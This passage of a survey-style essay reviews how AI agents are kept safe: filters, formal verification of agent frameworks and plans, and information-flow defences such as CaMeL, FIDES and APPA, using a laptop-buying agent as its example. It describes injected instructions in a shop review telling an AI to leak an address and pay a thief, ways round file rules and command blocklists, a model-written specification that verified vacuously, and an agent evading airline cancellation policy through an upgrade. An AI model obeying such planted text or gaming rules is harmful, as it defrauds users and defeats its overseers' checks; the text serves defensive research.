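Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. They admit that their model is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. Their theorems rule out an efficient filter that works for every possible model without looking inside it. They don't show that a filter fails on any particular model in use, since no one has shown that an ordinary model decodes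 hidden puzzles.

The theorems also don't undermine the budget monitor. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and overspending is easy to recognise because the monitor only has to add up payments. If a hidden message made the agent attempt a payment of $900, the monitor would refuse the payment without needing to detect the message. However, the monitor wouldn't prevent the agent from spending $595 on the wrong laptop.

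### People and sellers who adapt

Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under similar conditions. If other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. Even without this change, the evidence is modest, because a car that fails on average once in a million miles has about a 37% chance of completing that distance without a failure.

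A test measures how often an agent with behaviour π fails when situations come from some distribution D. After deployment, people respond to the agent, so the distribution becomes D(π). The test result still applies only if D(π) is close enough to D, and nobody can measure D(π) before the agent is in use. If the developer changes the agent in response to new data, people may adapt again.

In the purchasing example, sellers might discover that the agent always accepts a third counter-offer if it is within budget. They would then refuse to lower their prices before the third round. No seller would have done this during testing, because none had yet seen the agent bargain. The user may change too. They might read the first ten approval requests carefully and, if those purchases go well, approve the eleventh without looking. A simulated user won't do this unless somebody has programmed it to.

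Adversaries adapt deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. A page that diverts the agent may be so rare that random testing never finds it, but once an attacker finds one, every dishonest seller can copy it. Freezing the model would stop D(M, u) from changing with each update, but it would also give attackers as long as they liked to search it for weaknesses.

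Adaptation undermines statements about how often people do something, but not statements about what they are able to do. "Sellers may send any message, but they can't charge the card" stays true whatever sellers learn, provided that the payment system enforces it. The strategies of De Masellis and Goranko are robust for the same reason. But guarantees about what people are able to do leave out typical behaviour, which largely determines whether a purchase goes well.

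### What conventional security takes for granted

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reach a similar diagnosis from software engineering. They reviewed 50 papers relevant to the security of what they call open agentic systems. In such a system, a language model plans actions, uses tools and a lasting memory, runs with real privileges on somebody's machine, and can load extensions by outside developers. They argue that these systems violate four assumptions of conventional security:

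- Designers can specify acceptable behaviour before deployment. An agent's behaviour takes shape while it runs, from the model's outputs, retrieved text, tool results, memory and often vague requests.
- Tests and analysis can decide whether a system is fit for release. Chen and colleagues hold that no bounded set of tests and no static analysis can rule out unsafe behaviour on new inputs.
- Failures are exceptional. With broad powers and many outside components, partial compromise becomes a condition that operators have to manage.
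- Authority passes reliably from one party to the next. An agent's authority goes from the user through the model, its memory and its tools, and its meaning can shift at each step.

A request to buy a laptop for at most $600 doesn't settle whether the agent may open an account with a shop, accept its terms or give it the user's phone number. Even if nothing in the environment is deceptive, the agent must still decide how much authority it has.

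The claim about analysis before release is too broad if it includes the interface. Nobody can check in advance everything a model might attempt, but a developer can prove before release that a payment tool refuses any payment above the remaining budget, whatever the model writes. Chen and colleagues' own recommendations rely on such controls. They compare the agent to a partly trusted human delegate, whose employer limits the delegate's authority and prepares to recover from mistakes.

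They also found that research on attacks and benchmarks is more mature than research on operating agents safely. Only two of the 50 papers concerned operations, and 37 were preprints, so the evidence behind their recommendations is uneven.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to overcome these difficulties is "guaranteed safe AI", Dalrymple and colleagues' name for a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

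The world model must cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them. As in earlier work on verifying device drivers, it should allow at least everything that could happen, so that proofs about the model also hold in the world. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check every one. This is a good answer to adaptation if the set is large enough, because it then already includes the behaviour of, for example, a driver who becomes more aggressive, and the proof needs no revision.

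Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Anyone who uses the bound has to justify ε, and an estimate from past data has the same weakness as the million miles.

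For the purchasing agent, an overapproximate model would let sellers send any message and let the language model attempt any tool call. It would therefore include every diverting page without the modeller having to define one. The verifier could still prove that spending stays within $600, because the pay tool enforces the limit. It couldn't prove that the laptop matches its description unless the modeller again assumed that sellers are sincere.

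Overapproximation also can't account for things the model leaves out. A modeller who is unsure of the battery's condition can let it take any value, but only if the model includes the battery. If nobody thought of subscriptions, the model has no variable for them, and caution about the other variables won't protect the user from one.

### The dispute over modelling people

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The software of the Perseverance Mars lander had been formally verified, which guaranteed the absence of certain internal software faults but did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so such a proof would not address the other 80%.

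The objection is stronger where people are involved. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, a modeller would need to know who will read it, where they will repeat it and what their audience will believe. Dickson says it isn't even clear which minds to model. Detailed simulation is unlikely to help. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of two billion atoms, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

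A reader commented on Dickson's post that Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The correction is fair, because checking a sequence against a list doesn't require simulating a body. But this narrower guarantee doesn't show that a permitted sequence is harmless.

The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the wider programme by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A model can also omit detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most people. This approximation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could compare the robot's observations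 with the simulation and switch to a backup controller if they diverged. The example supports using simple models for physical things, but it gives little support for using them for sellers, who can study an agent and change their behaviour in response.

The same post recommends combining an advanced controller with a simpler, trusted one. The verifier then only needs to show that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety over the next few steps. This would work for bargaining, where the simple controller could stop sending messages and pay nothing. But a final payment may be irreversible, so the strict check has to come before it.

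Monitoring is also of limited use against a competent liar, because it detects only observations that conflict with the world model, and the liar supplies observations that agree with it.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the list will be complete or that anyone can check it.

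They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a successful plan needs a model that is accurate about the events in one course of action, while a guarantee needs one that is accurate about everything the system might do. The system's own model might also be in a form that no person could inspect.

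### The programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports this work through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out to show that AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees and, by doing so, to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", software that checks its outputs against a specification.

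The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that it no longer made sense to fund specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that it also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, and that rapid progress had falsified one of the programme's hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

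Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. In 2025, Dalrymple described one candidate for a demonstration, a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations. An earlier American programme set a good precedent by building verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

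Secure software would limit what a misbehaving agent could do, so a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who welcomes better software security, is too dismissive in calling it "not really an AI safety agenda". But ARIA's change of direction means that the programme's first demonstrations won't test whether anyone can model people well enough for a guarantee. The change isn't evidence that such models are impossible, because ARIA's stated reasons for it concern the pace and availability of AI.

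Work on the broader aim continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists teams developing mathematical languages for overapproximating many kinds of system, including one team working on certifying AI agents in the world. Ammann's examples of possible applications include operating-system kernels, electricity grids, clinical trials and robots working near people, but not agents that browse the open web or bargain with strangers.

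Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs faster to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to examine those most carefully. Even if a thousand AI agents wrote proofs about the laptop purchase, somebody would still have to decide what to assume about the sellers.

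## Machine-checked proofs of agent software and what they leave out

The $600 limit holds whatever sellers say, if the software around the agent enforces it. That software is ordinary code, so a verifier can analyse it without modelling people or web pages. Researchers have recently produced machine-checked proofs about such software, in which a computer checks every step. The remaining errors are mostly in the policies people write and in the code the proofs leave out.

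### A model that may do anything

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove safety properties of an agent's framework, the software that carries out a language model's requests, without assuming anything about the model. They use Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether a program meets its stated conditions. In their code, the language model is a function with a return type, called Action, and no body. The verifier has no code to analyse, so it must allow for every value of that type, a treatment verification researchers call "havoc". The proof covers a badly trained model, a model that follows an injected instruction and a deliberate saboteur, because each can only produce some sequence of actions.

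The type Action lists what the model may request, such as reading a file at a given path. The framework answers each request with an event, either an effect on the outside world or a refusal. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before the action, the action, the event and the state afterwards. For a pay tool, a policy might require the total in s′ to be at most $600 whenever e is a payment.

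A policy of this kind can't require truthfulness or forbid manipulation, because both depend on what a text means. Moon and Varshney exclude them. Their guarantee is independent of the model's intentions only in that no intention can produce a forbidden event, and the model still chooses among the permitted ones.

### The refinement proof

A framework's code contains many details that are irrelevant to safety. Moon and Varshney therefore use an abstract model, M, of the permitted behaviour and a more detailed model, I, of the implementation. They prove that I refines M, meaning that M can match every step of I.

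Write s –a/e→ s′ for a step of M in which action a produces event e, and r –a/f→ r′ for a step of I. The proof needs a relation R between the states of the two models and a relation Q between their events. Refinement has three conditions:

- (R1) The initial states of M and I are related by R.
- (R2) If s and r are related and I can take the step r –a/f→ r′, then M can take a step s –a/e→ s′ with the same action, such that s′ and r′ are related by R, and e and f by Q.
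- (R3) For each such pair of steps, Π_M(s, a, e, s′) implies Π_I(r, a, f, r′).

In the purchasing example, M could store the total spent in dollars, t, while I stores it in cents, c. R would require c = 100t, and Q would match "paid $400" with "charged 40,000 cents". If the programmer stores c as a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, the stored total wraps round to −25,536 after a $400 payment. The framework would then allow a second $400 payment, since −25,536 + 40,000 is 14,464. A refinement proof would expose this error at the first payment, because t would be 400 but c wouldn't be 40,000. The new states wouldn't be related by R, so R2 would fail.

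The main theorem is:

Suppose that I refines M and that Π_M holds at every step of every run of M, for every sequence of actions. Then Π_I holds at every step of every run of I, no matter what chooses the actions.

To prove it, take any run of I. By R1 it starts in a state related to M's initial state. Applying R2 at each step builds a run of M with the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies Π_M, so by R3 every step of the original run satisfies Π_I.

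The theorem is about events in a model. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney also have to assume complete mediation, which they call effect exclusivity. A deployed system can therefore fail in three ways:

- **The refinement proof fails.** Dafny reports this before anyone uses the system.
- **An effect bypasses the interface.** For example, the agent pays through a browser that has a saved card.
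- **The policy is incomplete.** It limits each payment to $600, for example, but not the total.

Dafny detects only the first kind of failure.

### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework in which an agent is a graph of steps and each action selects the next step. The verified interface has four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read only files inside its workspace, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps. Dafny verified each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then translated the program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events.

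The file rule shows that a policy can fall short of its purpose. The published theorem requires each recorded path to start with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../private/taxes.pdf meets this requirement, but the two dots lead out of that folder. Unless other code resolves such paths first, an agent could satisfy the rule and still read the tax file.

The proof also relies on Dafny's verifier and compiler and on the code that turns the model's output into an Action. It doesn't cover timing, concurrent programs, or faults in Python, the operating system and the hardware. It covers only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney name larger frameworks, with dozens of actions, as the next test of whether the method scales.

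### A safety condition about an empty list

Proofs like this used to require months of expert work. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs instead, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. They hid the implementation from the model while it formulated the safety property, because a model that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, which would permit any bug. Before the final verification, each specification had to be valid Dafny, and the proof had to fail both when the pipeline removed its main content and when a model inserted a plausible error.

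Moon and Varshney repeated the runs with the code visible to measure the effect of hiding it. One of their two test agents retrieves documents to answer questions, and may use only documents on an approved list. The template for safety properties had fields for tool calls and approved tools but none for documents. The model that couldn't see the code recorded each document as if it were a tool call. The resulting rule used the wrong names but still restricted which documents the agent could read.

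The model that could see the code noticed that documents aren't tool calls, and left the list of tool calls empty. The safety condition was:

for every i with 0 ≤ i < |calls|, calls[i] is on the approved list

If the list is empty, no such i exists, so the condition is vacuously true whatever the agent reads. The three checks altered other parts of the proof, so the specification passed them all, and Dafny verified it. Anyone who saw only the result would have believed that the agent's access was restricted.

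Moon and Varshney also propose checking that every list in a safety condition is non-empty in some state the system can reach. This would have caught the error, but it wouldn't catch a specification that records only some of the documents, so a person still has to compare the condition with what the agent does.

### What testers found in verified systems

Older verified systems had errors of the same kinds. One of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, IronFleet, was the pattern for Moon and Varshney's Dafny proof. The 16 bugs in the study were distributed as follows:

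| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The server deletes its saved data before it has written the replacement, so a crash in between loses the data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in the tool lets incorrect programs pass as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A test condition is always true |

The always-true condition was in a program for sharing photos. A user who can see the post "Uploaded" should also be able to see the photo, so the program should have checked that the photo wasn't missing. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't missing. It could reach that check only if the post said "Uploaded", so the check, like the condition on the empty list, couldn't fail.

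The other specification bug was in IronFleet. The server recognised repeated requests and carried each one out only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature. The omission may be acceptable for many applications, but if a server without the feature handled payments, a repeated request could charge the customer twice.

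One of the 11 bugs in connecting code resembles prompt injection. A server separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't mark any spaces or line breaks that were part of a client's data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. An agent framework has a similar weak point where it turns the model's text into actions. Moon and Varshney's proof limits the damage there, because misread text still becomes an Action, and the policy covers every Action. The agent may then take a different action from the one in the model's text, but only one that the policy permits.

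Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, which a proof that certain events never happen doesn't rule out. The verified systems still compare well with unverified ones. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in them, but found many when they reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems. The faulty parts of the verified systems were usually only a few hundred lines long, so testers knew where to look. A toolkit built for the study automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

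### Contracts on tools and proofs about plans

*Soteria* uses Dafny to verify the agent's plan instead of its framework. Each tool has a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. Policies are rules about the sequence of calls. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it:

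∀c: Cancel. ∃d: NoFlown. d ≺ c ∧ d.id = c.id ∧ d.result = true

That is, before every call c that cancels a reservation there must be a call d that checked the same reservation and returned "true".

Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan as a graph of tool calls and branches. Dafny then checks three things:

- At each call, what the plan has established so far implies the tool's precondition.
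- At each branch, at least one option is always available, so the plan can't get stuck.
- At the end of every path, the log of calls satisfies every policy.

In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. No path through the plan includes the required flight check, so Dafny rejects it. The planner receives the error and tries again.

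A model may not follow a plan even if the plan has been verified. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 74% of runs with unverified plans were free of violations, and verifying the plans raised this only to 80%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figure rose from 54% to 56%. Adding *Soteria*'s monitor raised both to 100%. As with the deadlocked teams in *TraceFix*, the weak assumption was that the model would comply. The monitor made that assumption unnecessary for rules about forbidden calls.

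With the monitor, *Soteria* had no violations on 207 tasks across four models, while the best other method avoided violations in 93% of runs. This is largely because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation. The result is good evidence that the monitor works, but it can't show that the rules are right. The researchers wrote 98 rules, spending a few hours on each of three benchmarks and using a language model for the first drafts. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules that misstated the policy and added others that were missing.

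In a run without safeguards, an agent upgraded a customer's reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline allows cancellation of business-class bookings. The benchmark gave the run full marks, although the policy doesn't permit this workaround. *Soteria*'s monitor would have stopped the run, because the agent never checked for flown segments. But an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and made the check would satisfy both of *Soteria*'s rules on cancellation, so some other rule would have to forbid the upgrade. The rule on flown segments also requires only that the check come before the cancellation, so it misses a passenger who boards between the two.

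The plan proofs assume that tools satisfy their contracts. If a tool returns a result that violates its contract, *Soteria* stops the run because the proofs no longer apply. By then the tool has already acted and may, for example, have moved money.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, show that a well-chosen rule can prevent leaks without judging what a text means. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because its user has a medical appointment, and its email to a colleague reveals what the appointment is for. A filter would have to recognise that the appointment's title is sensitive. Doshi and colleagues instead make every event, and anything derived from it, private to the people attending, and block private data from emails to anyone else. They checked a formal model of this design with Alloy, a tool that searches all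 runs up to a chosen size. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, but this doesn't rule out leaks in longer runs. The design also needs trustworthy privacy labels on every tool's data, and a company can more easily require these of its own tools than of a stranger's.

### Translating policies into formal language

All these proofs start from a formal statement of what someone wants. Dantas and colleagues consider translating ordinary language into such a statement the main bottleneck. They cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A planner or verifier accepts a valid translation even when its meaning is wrong, and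 its answer then applies to a different problem from the one described.

These figures are out of date, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. *PDDLCoder* (2026) also points out that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested more recent models on informal goals for testing video games and found that they were often highly accurate but still made subtle errors, some because the original wording was ambiguous. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they can't recover a decision that the policy's author never made, such as whether the $600 includes shipping. Neither set of results measures how well models translate safety policies, which may be harder because they must cover cases the author didn't have in mind.

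Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents. They rated the certainty of nine principal claims using GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", including the Planetarium figures and the claim that monitors can achieve perfect compliance in closed domains. Most of the seven are each based on a single study. The other two claims received "moderate", but neither shows that verification makes agents safer. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that models produce valid temporal logic formulas more than 90% of the time.

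The ratings are generous, because they start from "high", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low". The review also omits 11 studies that all three reviewers accepted when the researchers repeated their search in September 2026. Ten of these had been available at the time of the first search. A low rating applies to claims about how much the methods help in practice, for which the evidence is thin. It doesn't cast doubt on a theorem, which needs no replication.

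### Contracts with probabilities

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues for a design that combines different kinds of guarantees, but doesn't report building it. Each of the design's three layers has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee that holds with some probability, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

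Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot that visits residents of a care home. The user layer (U) checks that the plan fits the instructions and the home's rules, such as those on rest periods. The operational layer (O) checks that the robot is certified for current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The functional layer (F) controls speed and force during movement. They argue that no single check could do all this, because the information needed becomes available at different times. This argument is convincing for a robot. A purchasing agent also has to check the request before it sees the shop and the price afterwards, but it has no movement to control, so the functional layer would be of little use.

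If p_U, p_O and p_F are the probabilities that the layers' guarantees hold, then

P(all hold) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

For three layers at 99% each, the bound is 97%. It doesn't require the layers to fail independently. A more informative formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all hold) = P(Γ_U) · P(Γ_O | Γ_U) · P(Γ_F | Γ_U and Γ_O)

Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the first formula, but it is wrong as printed. If all three layers fail at exactly the same times, 1% of the time, the system is safe 99% of the time, but the bound gives 0.97 + 0.03 = 100%. Subtracting the probability that all three fail at once corrects the error. The case matters because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, layers that share one language model may well fail together.

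Nobody can yet supply reliable numbers for these formulas. Standard statistical bounds assume independent observations, but each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones. Each new version of the model also requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee slightly instead of voiding it. Such contracts require a way to measure the size of a violation, which exists for speeds and distances but not for the meaning of a plan. Their design covers only a single agent. They suggest another layer for messages from other agents, which would trace each instruction back to a person authorized to give it.

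### Why a general shell command empties the guarantee

Many agents have a tool that runs any command in a shell, the program that carries out commands typed by a user. Moon and Varshney warn that if a framework offers such a tool, its guarantee is only as strong as whatever restricts the tool. In their formalism, the action is Run(c), where c can be any text. If the policy permits every Run event, the theorem is still true, but it shows only that the agent runs commands. A single command can delete files, start another program or contact a server, and the framework records whatever the command does as one event.

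A policy could instead restrict the text of the command. One of *Soteria*'s rules for terminal tools forbids "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. But "find . -delete" also deletes the contents of a folder, and a short Python script can do the same. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether running it will delete a file, so a rule that blocks all harmful commands must also block some harmless ones. Allowing only a few exact commands would work, but the agent would no longer have a general shell.

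The sandbox around the shell has to provide the protection, and sandboxes sometimes fail. If the sandbox has no network connection or card details, the agent can run any command there without spending money, and a separate pay tool can enforce the $600 limit. The proof then only has to cover the pay tool, as long as the sandbox works.

A similar problem arises for an agent that shops through a web browser. The action click(x, y) has a precise type, two numbers, but its effect depends on the page. The same click might enlarge a photo on one page and place an order on another. A policy on coordinates can't distinguish the two. A policy on what the button does needs a reliable description of the button, but the seller supplies that description.

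Doshi and colleagues conclude that agents built for one task are easier to secure than general ones, because designers can say what such an agent should and shouldn't do. An agent buying the laptop might have the tools "search", "message a seller" and "pay". A verifier could handle these easily, but the agent couldn't buy from a shop that requires its own order form.

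## Experiments with restricted tool interfaces

Restricting an agent's tool interface can prevent useful work, and proofs about the interface don't measure how much. Since 2025, researchers have built agents that keep untrusted text away from the decisions it could corrupt, and have counted the attacks that succeed and the tasks the agents still complete.

### Separating planning from reading

Nobody can state in advance which texts will divert a model, so CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, accepts that some will. It aims to limit what a diverted model can do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

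- A privileged model receives the user's request, which the design treats as trusted, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts the items the plan asks for, such as a price. It has no tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
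- Before each call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The division between two models comes from an earlier design by Simon Willison. The division alone protects the choice of steps but not the values passed between them. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's email address in some messages and send him the time of a meeting. An injected message can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. CaMeL's labels record that the address came from untrusted messages, so a policy can stop the email.

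### A malicious shop page

For the purchasing agent, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
offers = search_marketplace("used laptop")
for offer in offers:
    page = read_page(offer.link)
    offer.price, offer.battery, offer.account = extract(page)
best = the offer with the healthiest battery at $600 or less
if user_approves(best):
    pay(best.account, best.price)
```

The function "extract" calls the quarantined model, which returns a price, the battery's remaining capacity as a percentage and an account number. Suppose one page offers a laptop for $430 and gives the battery's capacity as 95%, though the seller knows it is 50%. In a review on the same page, a thief instructs any AI that reads it to email the buyer's home address to the thief and to pay into the thief's account.

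The email is never sent, because the plan has no step that sends one and the quarantined model can't send one even if it follows the review's instructions. But the model may return the thief's account number, which the plan then passes to the pay tool. If the policy accepts only account numbers from the marketplace's records, the interpreter blocks the payment. A better plan would have taken the number directly from those records.

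The price also comes from the page. A policy that refused every payment with an untrusted argument would stop the agent from buying anything at a price the seller had set, so the policy must accept the price. The budget monitor limits the damage if the price is wrong.

The false battery figure gets through because it is a valid percentage and the plan relies on the page to supply it. It makes this laptop look like the best offer, so the user approves the purchase, and the agent pays the right seller $430 for a bad laptop without breaking any rule. Blocking all purchases that depend on sellers' descriptions would prevent this, but then the agent could hardly buy used goods. CaMeL addresses the assumption that no page changes the agent's goal, but not the assumption that sellers are honest.

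### FIDES and the AgentDojo benchmark

CaMeL's planner commits to a plan before it has seen any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft whose planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. If a tool returns data less trustworthy than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. FIDES treats everything the planner writes after opening the variable as untrusted.

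Two kinds of policy use the labels. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it, and a message may contain only data that all its recipients are allowed to read. FIDES can also limit the quarantined model's answer to a yes or no, and a policy may then let the planner act on it. A one-bit answer can't carry a new instruction from a web page, but the page can still cause the answer to be wrong. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case in which a deceptive email causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary.

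FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging applications. The benchmark's attacks are instructions hidden in data the agent reads. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded when there was no defence, and none succeeded with FIDES and its policies.

The defenses greatly reduced useful work even when there were no attacks. The undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four applications, compared with 50% for FIDES and 42% for an agent with the same policies but no hidden variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the agent without hidden variables grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, mainly because o1 used the variables better.

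Better models can't remove all of this loss. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks by design, because it gives the same label to instructions in a bill whether the user wants them followed or an attacker inserted them.

### Recovering from accumulated labels

An agent that works for longer has a further problem, because each thing it reads can only add restrictions. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, represent an agent's label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may receive its data and t is its level of trust. Reading something with the label (R′, t′) changes the agent's label to

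(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Suppose the purchasing agent starts with the label ({user, seller A, seller B}, trusted). It reads the user's bank balance, which only the user may see, so its label becomes ({user}, trusted) and it can no longer message either seller. It then reads a shop page, and its label becomes ({user}, suspicious), so it can't make a payment that requires trusted data. Reading more data can't restore either ability, because intersecting the sets of readers never adds a reader and taking the minimum trust level never raises it.

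When APPA refuses a call, it therefore also searches for permitted ways to continue. There are four:

- The agent completes a missing prerequisite, such as filing a form.
- An authorised person or program approves this one call, exactly as written.
- Approved software transforms the data, for example by removing names.
- A temporary copy of the agent does the reading and returns only values of a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list.

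With the last option, a copy of the agent could read the shop page and return "price: 430, battery: 95". The original agent never reads the page, so its label can stay the same. This works only if whoever configured the system decided to treat such values as trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious copy can return a false value of the right form.

They tested APPA on two benchmarks, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked goals and stolen data. Bench-Corp, which they wrote to exercise APPA's mechanisms, has 20 multi-step office scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. APPA completed 64–77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, compared with 83–98% for an undefended agent. On Bench-Corp it completed 87–91%, almost as many as without enforcement.

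Most of that success on Bench-Corp depended on recovery. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of tasks, but 56.5% when the researchers removed temporary copies, and 35% when they removed the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions, so counting only successful attacks would have shown no difference between them.

Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two configurations of FIDES on Bench-Corp, which completed 36–46% of tasks and let 26–35% of attacks succeed. These figures are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the researchers gave it policies that left out several restrictions the scenarios test, such as limits on exactly who may receive a document.

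### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so an agent may do an hour's work before the interpreter refuses the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan first. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, labels each value by its source, and uses a model checker to test rules such as

AG(pay ⇒ account_trusted)

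AG(pay ⇒ AF record)

where A means "on every path", G "at every moment" and F "at some later moment". The first rule requires a trusted account number for every payment. The second requires the agent to record every payment eventually. A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce the second rule, but a checker with the complete plan can reject a plan that never makes the record. If a rule fails, the privileged model receives a description of the failing path and rewrites the plan.

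*Soteria* also verifies plans, but its agents sometimes departed from them. This can't happen in CaMeLoT, because the interpreter runs the same program that the checker approved. However, the checker relies on assumptions about anything unknown before the run. It treats doubtful sources as untrusted, which blocks some safe plans, and CaMeL checks things like who can currently read a file during the run.

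Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, without any attacks and with plan repair almost entirely switched off. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT 51, but only 42 were completed under both. That last figure is the better guide to the combined system, because an approved plan still has to pass CaMeL's checks. In another 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that didn't do what the user had asked, so more tasks failed because of the planner's mistakes than because both systems blocked them (17).

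In a separate test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans for an agent that investigates security alerts, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often it would matter.

### Feedback after a blocked call

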